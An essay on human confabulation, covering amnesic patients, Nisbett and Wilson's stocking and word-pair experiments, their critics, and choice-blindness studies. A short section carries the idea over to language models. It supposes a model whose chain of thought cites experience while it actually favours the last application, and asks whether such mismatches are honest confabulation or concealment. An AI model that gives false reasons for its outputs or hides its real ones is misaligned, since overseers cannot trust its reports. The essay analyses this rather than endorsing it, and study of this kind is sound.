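# Human confabulation as a model for false self-explanations given without intent to deceive

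## What confabulation is and how it differs from lying

Confabulation is giving a false or ungrounded account without meaning to deceive and without realising that the account lacks grounds. Neurologists adopted the term in the early 1900s for patients with damaged memories, who might describe working at the office on a morning they had spent in a hospital bed. Psychologists and philosophers now also apply it to healthy people, mostly those who confidently give the wrong cause for a choice they made. A *self-explanation* is a person's own account of why they did, chose or said something. A *divergence* is a mismatch between the stated reason and the process that produced the behaviour. AI models also give reasons that diverge from the computation behind their answers, and the human cases may help in judging those reasons.

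### Patients who report events that never happened

Korsakoff's syndrome is a severe memory loss that follows a shortage of thiamine (vitamin B1), usually after years of heavy drinking. Patients are alert and can hold a conversation. Sergei Korsakoff, the Russian psychiatrist who described the condition in the 1880s, observed that many of them gave detailed accounts of events that had never happened (Schnider, 2003).

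*Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome* (Kopelman, 2023) describes one such patient, "C", a 61-year-old man who drank a bottle of whisky a day. In the early 2000s, he gave the year as 1976 and his age as 42. About ten weeks into his hospital stay, he said that he had arrived two days earlier. He said that he had not seen his brother for a long time because his brother had emigrated, but his brother visited every week. He also said that he had worked as an aircraft technician the year before, which had been true thirty years earlier. C's IQ was 90, compared with an estimated 101 before the illness, so a general collapse of intelligence does not explain these false statements.

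A patient may also confabulate to explain an earlier confabulation. Moscovitch's 1995 chapter *Confabulation* includes an interview with HW, a 61-year-old man with damage to both frontal lobes after a brain haemorrhage. HW said that he had been married for about four months, though his hospital record showed a marriage of more than thirty years. He also said, more or less correctly, that he had four children aged between 22 and 32. Asked how he had managed that in four months, he replied that he and his wife had adopted them. Moscovitch, who describes confabulation as "honest lying", calls the "four months" a primary confabulation, which HW gave as an honest answer to a question. He calls the adoption a secondary confabulation, which HW produced to reconcile his first answer with the children he knew he had. HW laughed and agreed that the story was a little strange, but when the interviewer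 asked whether he really believed it, he said yes.

The terms clinicians now use for the main types of confabulation come from a 1987 study by Kopelman. In *spontaneous* confabulation, the patient volunteers the false account. In *provoked* confabulation, a question draws it out, typically during a memory test. Many researchers had assumed that the spontaneous type was just a more severe form of the provoked one. Schnider, von Daniken and Gutbrod (1996) tested this assumption in 16 patients with severe amnesia in *The mechanisms of spontaneous and provoked confabulations*. They classed patients as spontaneous confabulators only if they had at some point acted on a confabulation, for example by packing a suitcase for a trip to give a speech to parliament rather than just talking about the speech. Six patients qualified. The researchers measured provoked confabulation by counting the false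 words each patient added when recalling a list. Healthy people add about one.

One woman packed her suitcase and said goodbye to a nurse because she believed her little boy needed feeding, though all her children were adults. She added no false words to the list, while another patient, who never confabulated in conversation, added 37. The study had only sixteen patients, but such clear cases in both directions are hard to explain if the two types of confabulation differ only in severity. Schnider and colleagues concluded that they are different disorders.

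They also tested the old idea that patients invent things to cover embarrassing gaps. If so, confabulators should readily answer questions about things that do not exist, such as "Who is Princess Lolita?". But the confabulators answered no more of these than other amnesic patients did. This is evidence against face-saving, the motive that would bring confabulation closest to deceit.

Kopelman reports that spontaneous confabulation usually fades between nine months and three years after onset, often leaving only the provoked kind. Healthy people also produce provoked confabulations, for instance when someone presses them for details of a holiday they only half remember. Provoked confabulation is therefore closer than spontaneous confabulation to everyday self-explanation, in which a person comes up with an answer after being asked "why?"

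### A narrow definition and a broad one

On the traditional definition, confabulations are false reports about memories, and clinicians usually add that the cause is brain damage. During the twentieth century, neurologists extended the term to patients whose memory may be intact. These included patients with *anosognosia*, who are unaware of their deficit or deny it, and may blame arthritis for a paralysed arm. Neurologists also applied the term to blind patients who insist that they can see, and to "split-brain" patients, in whom surgeons have cut the connection between the two halves of the brain.

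Hirstein (2009), in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a collection on the subject, finds fault with every part of the traditional definition. A patient who has named the wrong day four times running may say "Tuesday" on a Tuesday, and it seems arbitrary to exempt the one lucky answer. Some patients confabulate by drawing or pointing, without reporting anything in words. And many of the "memories" in Korsakoff's syndrome trace back to no memory at all, since the patient makes them up on the spot. Hirstein's own definition, from the 2005 book *Brain Fiction*, has six conditions. A person confabulates when she

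1. makes a claim,
2. believes it,
3. has poor grounds for it,
4. does not know that the grounds are poor,
5. ought to know that they are, and
6. is confident all the same.

This list is based on a theory of the damage. First, a source of knowledge fails, such as memory or the sense of one's own body. Then the brain's checking processes, which should have caught the bad output, fail too. Patients whose damage is confined to the rear parts of the memory system, around the hippocampus, freely admit that they cannot remember.

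The broad definition covers healthy people, but the condition that the speaker *ought* to know better fits them awkwardly. If the order of a series of interviews sways an interviewer, nothing in her brain has malfunctioned, and she could not discover the influence through introspection. *Stranger than Fiction* (Bortolotti, 2017), an essay on everyday confabulation, defines the term without that condition. On this account, people confabulate about a choice when they are ignorant of some of its key causes and sincerely make an ill-grounded claim about those causes. The claim must be sincere because knowingly reporting something untrue is a form of lying.

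In *'Faultless' ignorance*, Bortolotti and Cox (2009) point out that the conditions that give rise to confabulation probably differ in their neural basis, and that no single theory explains how all confabulations arise. HW and a healthy interviewer can both fit the broad definition even though quite different things happen in their brains, so a finding about one may not apply to the other. The broad definition is still more useful here, because the narrow one excludes false self-explanations by healthy people before anyone has examined them.

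### One sentence, five states of mind

Suppose an interviewer sees five equally experienced candidates for a job and picks the one she saw last. When a colleague asks why, she answers, "I chose her for her experience." Everything in this example stays fixed except the interviewer's state of mind.

| Case | What is in the interviewer's mind |
|---|---|
| Lie | She knows that experience had nothing to do with it, and wants her colleague to believe that it did. |
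| Concealment | She thinks that experience counted a little, and knows that the fresh impression of the last interview counted far more. She mentions only experience so that her colleague will not learn the rest. |
| Honest mistake | She has misread a date on the CV, believes that the last candidate has five extra years in the job, and picks her for that. |
| Self-deception | Her own notes show that she nearly always favours the last candidate. She wants to think of herself as fair, explains the notes away, and comes to believe that experience decided it. |
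| Confabulation | She has no idea that the order swayed her. Experience occurs to her as a good reason for hiring someone, and she takes it to have been her reason. |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of a *lie* as a statement that the speaker believes to be false, made to another person so that this person will believe it. The statement does not have to be false. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner lies to his captors about a comrade's hiding place by sending them to a cemetery, and the comrade turns out to be there. Someone who passes on a falsehood in good faith has not lied.

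*Concealment* is withholding or misstating a reason that one has access to, so that someone else does not learn it. A person can do this by lying, staying silent, or carefully choosing true statements. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend that week. Mary truthfully replies that he has had mononucleosis for two weeks, but leaves out that she went on a date with him the night before, which someone looking only for false statements would miss.

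The interviewer who misread the CV explains her choice accurately, because she did choose the candidate for the experience she thought she saw. In practice, this kind of error can be hard to distinguish from confabulation. Bortolotti allows that a hidden influence may work by affecting what a person perceives, and the interviewer may have misread the date because she had already warmed to the last candidate. The question "Why did you choose her?" is also ambiguous. It can be a request for the cause of the choice or for a justification, and an interviewer who hears it as the latter may simply be listing the candidate's strengths.

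No sharp line separates confabulation from self-deception, which Hirstein describes as believing something despite having good evidence against it. In both cases the speaker is sincere, which means only that they believe the explanation while giving it. A sincere explanation can still be false, and it can be very convenient for the speaker.

### What has to be shown

All five interviewers say the same words, so nobody can tell them apart by the words alone. To call an explanation a confabulation, an investigator must show that it misstates the cause or lacks grounds, and separately that the speaker believed it. Hirstein's definition requires this belief, so anyone who applies the label is also claiming that the speaker was sincere.

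It is often easy to show that a claim about the past is false. Moscovitch notes that many confabulated stories are coherent and quite ordinary, and that clinicians expose them by asking relatives or by comparing what the patient said on other occasions. Relatives and hospital files cannot establish why an interviewer preferred one candidate, but an experimenter can shuffle the order of candidates across many interviewers and see whether the last one is still preferred. This evidence is strong for the group but weaker for any single interviewer, because some may really have based their choice on the candidates' experience.

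Sincerity is harder to establish because nobody can observe a belief directly. The best clinical evidence comes from patients who act on their stories to their own disadvantage, since a liar would gain nothing by doing so. Schnider describes a dentist who repeatedly left the hospital, convinced that patients were waiting at his clinic, and a tax accountant who walked out to catch a taxi that was not there to a meeting with the county's financial director. Another patient, in hospital in Berne, conceded that the view from the window did not look like Bordeaux but insisted, "I am not crazy, I know that I am in Bordeaux!"

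Provoked confabulation rarely comes with such good evidence that the speaker believes it. A 53-year-old woman in the study by Schnider and colleagues invented reasons why her hospital had to be in a different city, and unrealistic plans for her day. She did so only when asked, and never acted on what she said. The researchers could not tell from her behaviour whether she believed it. Behaviour usually doesn't settle the question for everyday self-explanations either. The interviewer who cites experience, for example, has no reason to do anything afterwards that would show whether she believes her explanation.

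Two kinds of observation can cast doubt on a speaker's apparent ignorance. In *covert detection*, a person notices a mismatch but does not mention it. If they then give an explanation as though nothing were wrong, that is evidence against their sincerity. In *implicit awareness*, a person's behaviour shows sensitivity to a fact that they verbally deny. This is more ambiguous, because people can react to things they cannot report.

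### The word applied to language models

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict the next word, or piece of a word, and writes its replies by repeating this prediction. Many models write out their reasoning before the answer, in what is called a *chain of thought*. It reads like a self-explanation, but it may not match the computation that produced the answer.

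In AI, "confabulation" usually has another meaning. The US standards agency NIST uses it in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) for false content that a system presents with confidence, such as an incorrect summary of a patient's records. That definition does not involve belief or intent. *The Character of Confabulation*, a 2026 paper, applies Kopelman's two types to a small language model answering trivia questions. With its reasoning mode on, the model attempted every question and confabulated 66% of the time (29% classed as spontaneous and 37% as provoked). With the mode off, it declined to answer 69% of the questions. Every answer followed a question, however, so "spontaneous" here can only describe a confident and elaborate manner, not the absence of a prompt.

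Those errors concern the world, as do the ones Chacón Sartori (2026) reports in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*. Language models tuning a compiler, the software that turns program code into machine instructions, often made changes that worked but misidentified why they worked. The models were wrong about the compiler, but this doesn't show whether they were also wrong about what had led them to pick those changes.

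A false self-explanation would look more like the interviewer's. Suppose a model ranks job applications, favours whichever file comes last, and writes in its chain of thought that this applicant has the most experience. Checking the CVs would show whether the applicant has the most experience, but not whether experience decided the ranking, so the explanation could be false even if the claim about the applicant is true.

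Under the rule *innocent by default*, an investigator treats a mismatch between the stated reason and the real one as confabulation unless there is evidence of concealment. Many people would apply this rule to the interviewer. Should someone who finds the same pattern in a model apply it too, or first find out whether the model had access to the real reason and left it out?

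## Nisbett and Wilson's experiments on why people chose as they did

Real shoppers have behaved much like the imagined interviewer who favours the last candidate she sees. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe a survey in which they laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. Shoppers preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when the interviewer asked for reasons, and virtually everyone denied that it might have mattered when asked directly.

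Nisbett and Wilson, two social psychologists at the University of Michigan, used the stockings experiment and many others to argue that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments and choices. Earlier psychologists had suggested this, but their evidence came from perception and memory, where people usually can't explain how they reached an answer. Someone who has just recalled their mother's maiden name, for example, can only say that it came to them. But the same person can readily explain why they like a colleague. If people can't observe the process, we still need to explain where these fluent answers come from and why some of them are right.

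### Influences that people denied

In most of the experiments, the researchers gave several groups the same task, changed one detail between the groups, and compared the responses. They then asked participants about that detail. If the groups responded differently, the detail had made a difference, regardless of what participants said about it.

Nisbett and Wilson found the position effect by accident, while trying without success to influence shoppers through the smell of the garments. In a companion survey, 378 people judged four different nightgowns and again strongly favoured the right-most one. The stockings give clearer evidence because the nightgowns differed, so one may really have been better than another. Nisbett and Wilson suspected that people had carried over a shopper's habit of holding off on the first things they see in favour of later ones. When asked whether position had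 affected their choice, people usually gave the interviewer "a worried glance", as if they had misunderstood the question or were dealing with a madman.

In a second experiment, 81 male psychology students memorised a list of word pairs and then did a word-association task. One pair was "ocean–moon", which the researchers hoped would make students more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. All eight such pairs raised the share of target answers, on average from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave a pair as the reason for an answer. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mother used it, or that they liked the box.

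These reasons are less clearly false than the shoppers'. If a cue raises an answer from 10% to 20%, about half of the students who gave that answer would have given it anyway, and nobody can tell which ones. The cue could work only on students who already knew the brand, so Tide's fame was probably part of the true cause. Nisbett and Wilson concede that the influences they introduced may often have been necessary for a response without being sufficient, and that participants may have been right that something else mattered more.

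When the experimenters asked specifically about the word pairs, about a third of the students agreed that the pairs had probably affected them. To check whether this was real insight, Nisbett and Wilson divided the number of students who reported an influence by the estimated number who had been influenced. The result ranged from 0% to 244% across the eight target words, so for some words nobody reported an influence that had occurred, and for others many more students reported one than had probably been influenced.

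A third experiment concerned the *halo effect*, in which a general impression of a person affects judgments of their particular traits. Participants watched an interview with a college teacher who had a European accent. Half saw him behave warmly, and half saw him as a rigid and distrustful autocrat. His appearance, mannerisms and accent were essentially the same in both versions, but most people who saw the warm version found them attractive, and most who saw the cold version found them irritating. Participants strongly denied that their liking for the teacher had affected these ratings. Those who saw the cold version also reversed cause and effect, saying that these traits had made them like him less.

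Nisbett and Wilson also drew on a 1931 experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier. People had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for a person to hold one and reach the other. The hardest solution was to fix a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people got stuck, Maier casually set a cord in motion as he walked past, and they typically found this solution within 45 seconds. When asked how they got the idea, they gave answers such as "It just dawned on me." A psychology professor described picturing monkeys swinging from trees. After persistent questioning, slightly less than a third mentioned the moving cord.

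Maier showed some participants a decoy before the real hint. He twirled a weight on a cord, which he had shown to be useless for solving the problem. All of these participants credited the decoy and denied that the real hint had played any part. This casts doubt on the reports of the one-third who correctly credited the real hint. They may have remembered how the moving cord helped them, or they may have picked the most plausible hint they had seen.

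### Influences that people claimed but did not have

People also made the opposite error. In one experiment, 152 students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some read the full passage, while others read a version that left out a description of the baby's messy crib, a description of the baby herself, or both. The cuts made no detectable difference to the emotional impact students reported, with averages differing by less than 0.1 on a seven-point scale. But 86% of those who had read the crib description said it had increased the impact.

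In another experiment, 90 students watched a documentary about poor Jewish people in large cities. Some heard a power saw running in the hall outside, and others saw the film slightly out of focus. Neither distraction detectably affected their ratings of the film. Yet 55% of the noise group said the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings. Only 27% of the out-of-focus group blamed the poor focus, a result Nisbett and Wilson describe as their first and only demonstration of reasonably good accuracy. Another 75 students predicted how much electric shock they would accept in an experiment. An assurance that the shocks would do "no permanent damage" made no difference to the predictions, though most of the students who had read it said it did.

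These results are weaker evidence of error than those of the stocking experiment. It is harder to show that something had no effect than that it had one, and a small effect can easily go undetected in groups of about thirty people. An average effect of zero can also hide opposite effects on different people. Some students said that the description of the baby had reduced the story's impact and others said that it had increased it, and a few in each group may have been right. The experimenter had also apologised for the noise before asking about it, which invited people to agree that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that such cues could have contributed to the results.

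### Plausible causes in place of observed ones

Nisbett and Wilson propose that people answer "why" questions by judging plausibility. For example, a man who is asked why he enjoyed a party says that he liked the people there. On their account, he asks himself why people in general enjoy parties, comes up with a sensible answer, and quickly checks it against what he privately knows, for instance that his six worst enemies were not there. He then states it with confidence. This may feel to him like introspection, but on their account he has not looked back at how his enjoyment arose.

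The theories behind such answers have several sources. Some are explicit rules, as when a driver says that she stopped because the light changed. Others are assumptions people learn from their culture, such as that flowers please people, or patterns they believe they have noticed in their own lives. When none of these helps, people may pick a cause that resembles the effect. Most of the theories may well be true in general. Good knitting and sheer fabric are reasons to like stockings, but they cannot explain a choice between identical pairs. Position on a table does not come to mind because it does not resemble a reason for liking anything.

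This account also predicts that people will be right when the real cause is easy to notice and is the kind of thing they expect to have that effect. If a stranger has just hit someone, that person will correctly explain why they dislike the stranger. Studies of stockbrokers and clinical psychologists had found at least some match between the factors these professionals said they relied on and the factors that predicted their judgments. Nisbett and Wilson reply that the professionals had learned in training which factors ought to count, and could probably have given the same answers before seeing any stocks or patients.

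The main evidence for the theory comes from people who did not take part in the experiments. If participants work out their reasons from shared beliefs, an outsider with the same beliefs should give the same answers. In the *Rabbit, Run* experiment, students who had not read the deleted passages predicted almost exactly the effects that the other students wrongly reported. In the word-pair experiment, outsiders' guesses about which cues would work correlated with participants' reports, but both the guesses and the reports correlated slightly negatively with the cues' true effects.

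Nisbett and a colleague, Nancy Bellows, ran the fullest test. Women read a long file on an applicant for a job as a crisis-centre counsellor. The researchers varied whether the applicant was attractive, whether she had superb academic credentials, whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, whether she had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. Readers rated the applicant on four qualities and said how much each of these five facts had influenced each rating. Observers, who never saw a file, answered general questions, such as how a person's attractiveness would affect how much they liked that person. The table shows the correlations Nisbett and Wilson report, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

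| Judgment of the applicant | Readers' reports compared with observers' predictions | Readers' reports compared with true effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy for clients | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

Readers and observers both identified very accurately what had affected the readers' judgments of the applicant's intelligence, and the observers' predictions correlated 0.98 with the true effects. Both groups were wrong in much the same way about the other three judgments. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that even a correct explanation is not evidence of introspection if an outsider could have given it. They proposed a stricter test, which counts people as aware of an influence only if they report it more accurately than an observer who has a general description of the situation.

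### How the choice of cases limits the conclusion

Nisbett and Wilson say they chose situations largely because they expected people to be wrong about their reasons. They looked for influences that people would miss and irrelevant details that people would think were important. The experiments therefore show that people can be wrong about their reasons, but not how often they are wrong in general.

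Nisbett and Wilson add that this attempt to bias the experiments mostly failed. Most of the details they expected to influence people had no effect, many they expected to have no effect did have one, and their own predictions were no more accurate than the participants' reports. This makes it less likely that they were choosing situations where they already knew participants would be wrong. It also fits their theory, since psychologists share most of their culture's beliefs about what causes what.

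The cases are still not representative, because the researchers concentrated on details where the obvious answer and the truth seemed likely to differ, and they usually asked about one planted detail rather than a person's main reasons. The stockings are an extreme case because the pairs were identical, so any reason that cited a difference in quality had to be false. Someone choosing between two jobs has real differences to consider, and may well describe them correctly. The experiments show that healthy adults readily give confident, wrong explanations in several kinds of judgment, but not how common such errors are in daily life. They are too selective to support Nisbett and Wilson's remark that their evidence fits "the most pessimistic view" of people's accuracy.

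### Whether the experiments tested self-knowledge fairly

In a 1978 reply, Smith and Miller argued that nothing could refute the theory as stated. If a wrong answer is evidence that people lack access to their mental processes, and a right answer is evidence only that they hold a correct theory, then no answer could be evidence of access. The comparison with observers partly addresses this objection, because it would count against the theory if participants answered more accurately than observers. Smith and Miller also objected that the original paper never defined the "processes" that people supposedly cannot report.

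They also found that several of the studies had used inappropriate statistical tests. When they reanalysed the data on the job applicant, they found clear evidence that readers did have access to what had influenced them. The published correlations are fragile because each compares only five pairs of averages, one pair for each fact about the applicant. With so few points, a correlation near 0.1 is compatible with a strong relationship in either direction. Averages can also hide accurate reports by individuals. Suppose that the spilled coffee made one reader like the applicant more and another like her less by the same amount, and that both said so. The average effect and the average report would both be zero, even though both readers were right. Nisbett and Wilson had called accuracy on these judgments "literally nil", which was too strong. The criticism does not undermine the results on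 the stockings or Maier's decoy, though, because neither depends on these correlations.

Smith and Miller also suspected that the paper served to protect a theory in trouble, *attribution theory*, which holds that people's feelings and behaviour depend on what they take to be the causes of their own reactions. In one experiment Nisbett had helped to run, people with insomnia took a dummy pill at bedtime. Some were told that it would make them alert, and the researchers expected them to blame the pill for their restlessness, worry less and fall asleep sooner. They reported falling asleep 28% faster, while those told that the pill would relax them took 42% longer. But nobody described this reasoning. They mentioned exams, roommates and girlfriends, and insisted that they had forgotten about the pill.

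If people cannot observe their own reasoning, their failure to report it does not count against attribution theory. A simpler explanation is that they never did this reasoning. Nisbett and Wilson anticipated this objection and replied that, whatever the process was, the instructions about the pill made the difference and no participant mentioned them. This is a fair defence of the claim that people missed an influence, but it does not show that they failed to report a particular train of thought, because nobody has shown that they had one.

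Ericsson and Simon gave the most detailed response in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980). They agreed that many participants in these experiments had inferred their reasons, but blamed this on the questions. In their model, people can reliably report what they were paying attention to, because that information passes through short-term memory. People should give these reports during the task or straight afterwards, and should be asked what they remember thinking on a particular occasion. They cannot report automatic steps, and they start to theorise when asked for motives or generalisations.

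Many of the 1977 questions don't meet these conditions. In one experiment that Nisbett and Wilson discuss, the interviewer told participants that they had taken more electric shock than average and asked why they thought that was. Ericsson and Simon point out that no participant could remember the answer, because nobody had been comparing themselves with another group while taking the shocks. The same problem affects any experiment that compares groups, because the researcher can see both groups but each participant has been in only one.

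Under better conditions, people's reports can match their behaviour closely. Ericsson and Simon cite a card-sorting study in which people stated a rule before placing each card. On all but 11 of 34,408 trials, they put the card where they had said they would. Ericsson and Simon also reread Maier's results. Everyone who described reaching the solution in more than one step mentioned his hint, while the participants who didn't mention it said the solution had come to them in a single step. These participants may never have held the hint in mind long enough to remember it. That would explain why they didn't mention it, but not why those who saw the decoy credited the wrong hint.

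Their complaint about delay is less convincing, since Nisbett and Wilson say that in almost all the research they describe, participants answered immediately, often within seconds. Later evidence also suggests that asking promptly does not ensure an accurate report. In *The validity of verbal protocols*, Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989) had 24 students solve anagrams, add numbers, choose between gambles and complete visual patterns. Students who described their thoughts immediately after each problem forgot or made up a substantial amount on all four tasks, judging by what people said when thinking aloud. Thinking aloud may itself change how people reason, since it raised accuracy on the gambles by 20 percentage points and lowered it on addition by 14.

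### Whether the shoppers told what they knew

Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, set out requirements for an adequate test of awareness and judged that the stocking survey failed at least one of them. One difficulty arises if, as the shopping-around explanation holds, shoppers examined the pairs from left to right and tended to favour whichever they saw last. The order of inspection would then have influenced them directly, and position on the table would have mattered only because it set that order. A shopper could honestly deny caring about position, and nobody asked about order. Sher and Winkielman (2014) accepted that evidence for unconscious influence is only as good as the measure of what people can report, but replied that Newell and Shanks had understated how much evidence there is.

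*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical rereading of the experiments, defends the shoppers more fully. It argues that sceptics have confused a decision-making process with the causes of that process. Introspection is supposed to reveal the process, such as comparing the fabrics and coming to prefer one. The position of the stockings may explain the result of the comparison, but introspection could never have revealed that influence. On this view, a shopper who says "I liked the knit" may be accurately reporting what went through her mind.

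Bortolotti shows what this might look like with three imaginary shoppers. Sylvia makes an honest mistake, like the interviewer who misread a date on a CV. She wrongly sees one pair as the brightest, perhaps because of where it lies, and chooses it because it looks brightest to her. Roberto, the only one who confabulates, does not know what swayed him and comes to believe that his pair is the brightest while explaining his choice. Swati takes the question as a request for a justification and gives one. All three could give the same answer, and the survey did not record what shoppers noticed before they chose, so it cannot show how many of the 52 were like Roberto.

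This weakens the stocking experiment as evidence against introspection, but it does not make the shoppers right about why they chose. Someone asking "why that pair?" usually wants to know what made the difference, and a shopper who cites a finer knit is wrong about that. Nisbett and Wilson had already accepted that people know what they are attending to, feeling and planning. Their main claim was about what produces those thoughts and feelings, and it is largely conceded in the philosophical defence.

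### Later measurements of accuracy

Almost thirty years after Nisbett and Wilson's paper appeared, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, called it perhaps the most cited article in the recent history of consciousness studies, but could find no active research programme that continued its work. The best recent measurements suggest that self-knowledge is much better than the paper implied.

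In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) asked participants to make 100 choices between pairs of rental homes or pairs of films. Each option had nine features, such as size and kitchen quality for the homes. Afterwards, participants reported how much each feature had influenced their choices and whether they had used shortcuts, such as deciding based on a single feature. The researchers fitted mathematical models to each person's choices to estimate how much weight that person had actually given each feature, then compared these estimates with the reports.

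The average correlation between a person's reported and estimated weights was 0.80 in the first study of homes, 0.86 in the second and 0.57 for films. About half of the participants in the home studies had relied on a single feature, so they only had to name it to be accurate. Without such participants, the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82 for homes and 0.52 for films. Participants were worse at identifying their overall method. Between 35% and 47% did so correctly, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

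Morris and colleagues then applied a version of the 1977 test. Each observer saw all the choices that one participant had made, and earned more money for judging that person's weights and method more accurately. The original participants were not paid for accuracy, but their correlations were still 27% higher than the observers' in one comparison and 78% higher in the other. This test was harder than Nisbett and Wilson's, which required people only to beat observers who had a general description of the situation.

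This does not prove that they introspected. They might remember past choices or have theories about themselves that a stranger would lack, such as "I hate small homes". Morris and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the full explanation, partly because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate. The researchers also looked for ways to predict who would be accurate and found none. Even people's ratings of their own capacity for insight did not predict accuracy.

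The researchers described the home-rental task to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the average correlation. The mean prediction was 0.44, and only three predicted a correlation as high as 0.80. The experts had underestimated people's self-knowledge, at least for this kind of choice.

The new findings are compatible with the stocking survey because they concern a different kind of influence. Participants saw the nine features listed in a table and knew that these were what they were choosing between. The experimenters had also told them to pay attention to how they made their choices. Nobody asked whether an option's place on the screen had mattered, so a person could report the weight of every feature correctly and still have missed a position effect. Morris and colleagues suggest combining the two lines of work by using subtle visual cues to change how people choose, then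 testing whether they can report the change.

Farber (2026) got a less favourable result in a student thesis on food choice. Farber asked 471 people to make 27 choices between foods that varied on nine features, and then to rank the features by importance. Only 12.9% ranked first the feature that had mattered most in their choices, which suggests almost no self-knowledge, since random guessing would produce a match about 11% of the time. However, 27 choices may be too few to estimate accurately what each person relied on, so some of the mismatches may come from estimation errors. Morris and colleagues used 100 choices per person because their simulations showed that they needed a large number to estimate individual weights accurately.

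Self-knowledge may also vary from one decision to the next. In *People confabulate with high confidence when their decisions are supported by weak internal variables* (2021), participants attended to one of two objects, such as a face or a spiral, while a computer inferred which one from their brain activity. A cue then indicated which object they had attended to, but on a quarter of the trials it was false. People confabulated with high confidence when the internal evidence for their decision was weak because they had attended only slightly more to one object than to the other. A shopper choosing between identical stockings may likewise have very little evidence to draw on when asked for a reason.

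### Whether the participants believed their reasons

The participants had little to gain from misleading anyone. Nisbett and Wilson deliberately chose mostly trivial tasks, such as picking a pair of stockings, so that people would not need to protect their self-esteem. They contrast these with studies of bystanders, who might have moral reasons to deny that other people's presence had stopped them from helping.

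Some participants also rejected the experimenter's explanation, so they do not seem to have been saying whatever would please him. In the electric-shock experiment, people had taken a dummy pill that supposedly caused palpitations and trembling. The researchers expected them to blame the pill for their symptoms and so tolerate more shock. These participants took four times as much current as people who could blame only the shock, but only 3 of the 12 interviewed said they had blamed the pill. One typical answer was that the person had built radios as a boy and might have got used to shocks. When the experimenter explained the theory, participants typically found it interesting and thought it probably applied to many people, but not to themselves.

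The observers' predictions also suggest that people can arrive at these answers honestly, by reasoning from ordinary beliefs. Observers had made no choice and had nothing to hide, yet they gave the same wrong answers as the participants. But this agreement cannot rule out other motives. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, argued that the 1977 data do not hold up after allowing for *demand characteristics*, the cues in an experiment that suggest how participants should respond. Observers who read about an experiment can pick up the same cues, so the two groups might agree because they made the same guess about what the researcher wants to hear.

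Nisbett and Wilson concede that shoppers might have denied the influence of position to avoid looking foolish. But a shopper could only have concealed that influence deliberately if she knew about it, and the researchers themselves had only discovered it by accident. More likely, an insincere shopper saw no difference between the pairs, took the last one she looked at, and knowingly made up a reason, such as "the knit", because she felt she ought to have one. An experimenter could have looked for such cases by asking shoppers afterwards, in private, whether they had really noticed any difference, or by paying them to identify identical pairs. Nisbett and Wilson report no such check, so the evidence that the shoppers believed their own explanations is indirect.

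## Choice blindness, or defending a choice one did not make

The stocking survey could not show what any one shopper had been thinking, but an experiment published in 2005 by researchers at Lund University in Sweden comes closer. They let people choose between two photographs, used a trick from stage magic to secretly give them the one they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. Most people did not object, and many explained a choice they had never made. The researchers used the term *choice blindness* for cases where people fail to report such a swap, often while giving reasons for the option they did not choose.

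People might notice the swap and keep quiet, for example out of politeness. Their reasons would then not be confabulations, and the name "choice blindness", which implies that they do not notice, would not fit.

### The card trick

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision task*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter swapped the faces:

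1. The experimenter shows the two photographs. Behind each one is a hidden card with the other face on it.
2. The participant points to the face they prefer.
3. The experimenter lays the photographs face down and slides a hidden card across the table. It shows the face the participant rejected.
4. The participant picks up the card and explains why they chose that face.

The swap took about two seconds. Scientific American's *When Free Choice Is an Illusion* explains why nobody saw it. The tabletop and the backs of the original photographs were black, so the chosen photograph seemed to vanish when it lay face down. The hidden card had a red back, and people reached for that. The experimenter later swept the black-backed photographs into his lap.

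With this method, an experimenter can show that one particular person's explanation is false, which comparisons between groups, such as those that shuffle the order of job candidates, usually cannot do. In the card trick, the experimenter saw which face each person pointed to. As Johansson (2006) notes in the thesis *Choice Blindness*, there are only two options, so a swap always gives people the face they did not want. One man who received the wrong photograph said that he liked the woman's earrings, but the woman he had chosen wore none. The earrings therefore cannot have been why he chose her, even though the trick does not reveal his actual reason.

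The researchers excluded two people who saw through a clumsy swap, which left 354 swaps. Participants noticed 46 of these (13%) at the time, counting any sign that they thought something had gone wrong. Afterwards the researchers interviewed everyone, explained the trick, and let anyone who said they had noticed something pick out the photographs they suspected. These later identifications brought the total to no more than 26%. People noticed swaps between dissimilar faces no more often than swaps between similar ones. They noticed more swaps when they had unlimited time to choose, but even then they noticed no more than 27% of swaps between dissimilar faces at the time.

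### What people said about the wrong face

The researchers also asked each person to explain three choices that had not been swapped. Independent raters, who did not know which choices had been swapped, scored every explanation from 1 to 5 for emotion, detail and certainty. Explanations of real and swapped choices received similar scores, were similar in length, contained as much laughter, and were equally likely to give no reason. The only difference was that people explaining a swapped choice questioned their own motives more often, though in only 5% of those explanations.

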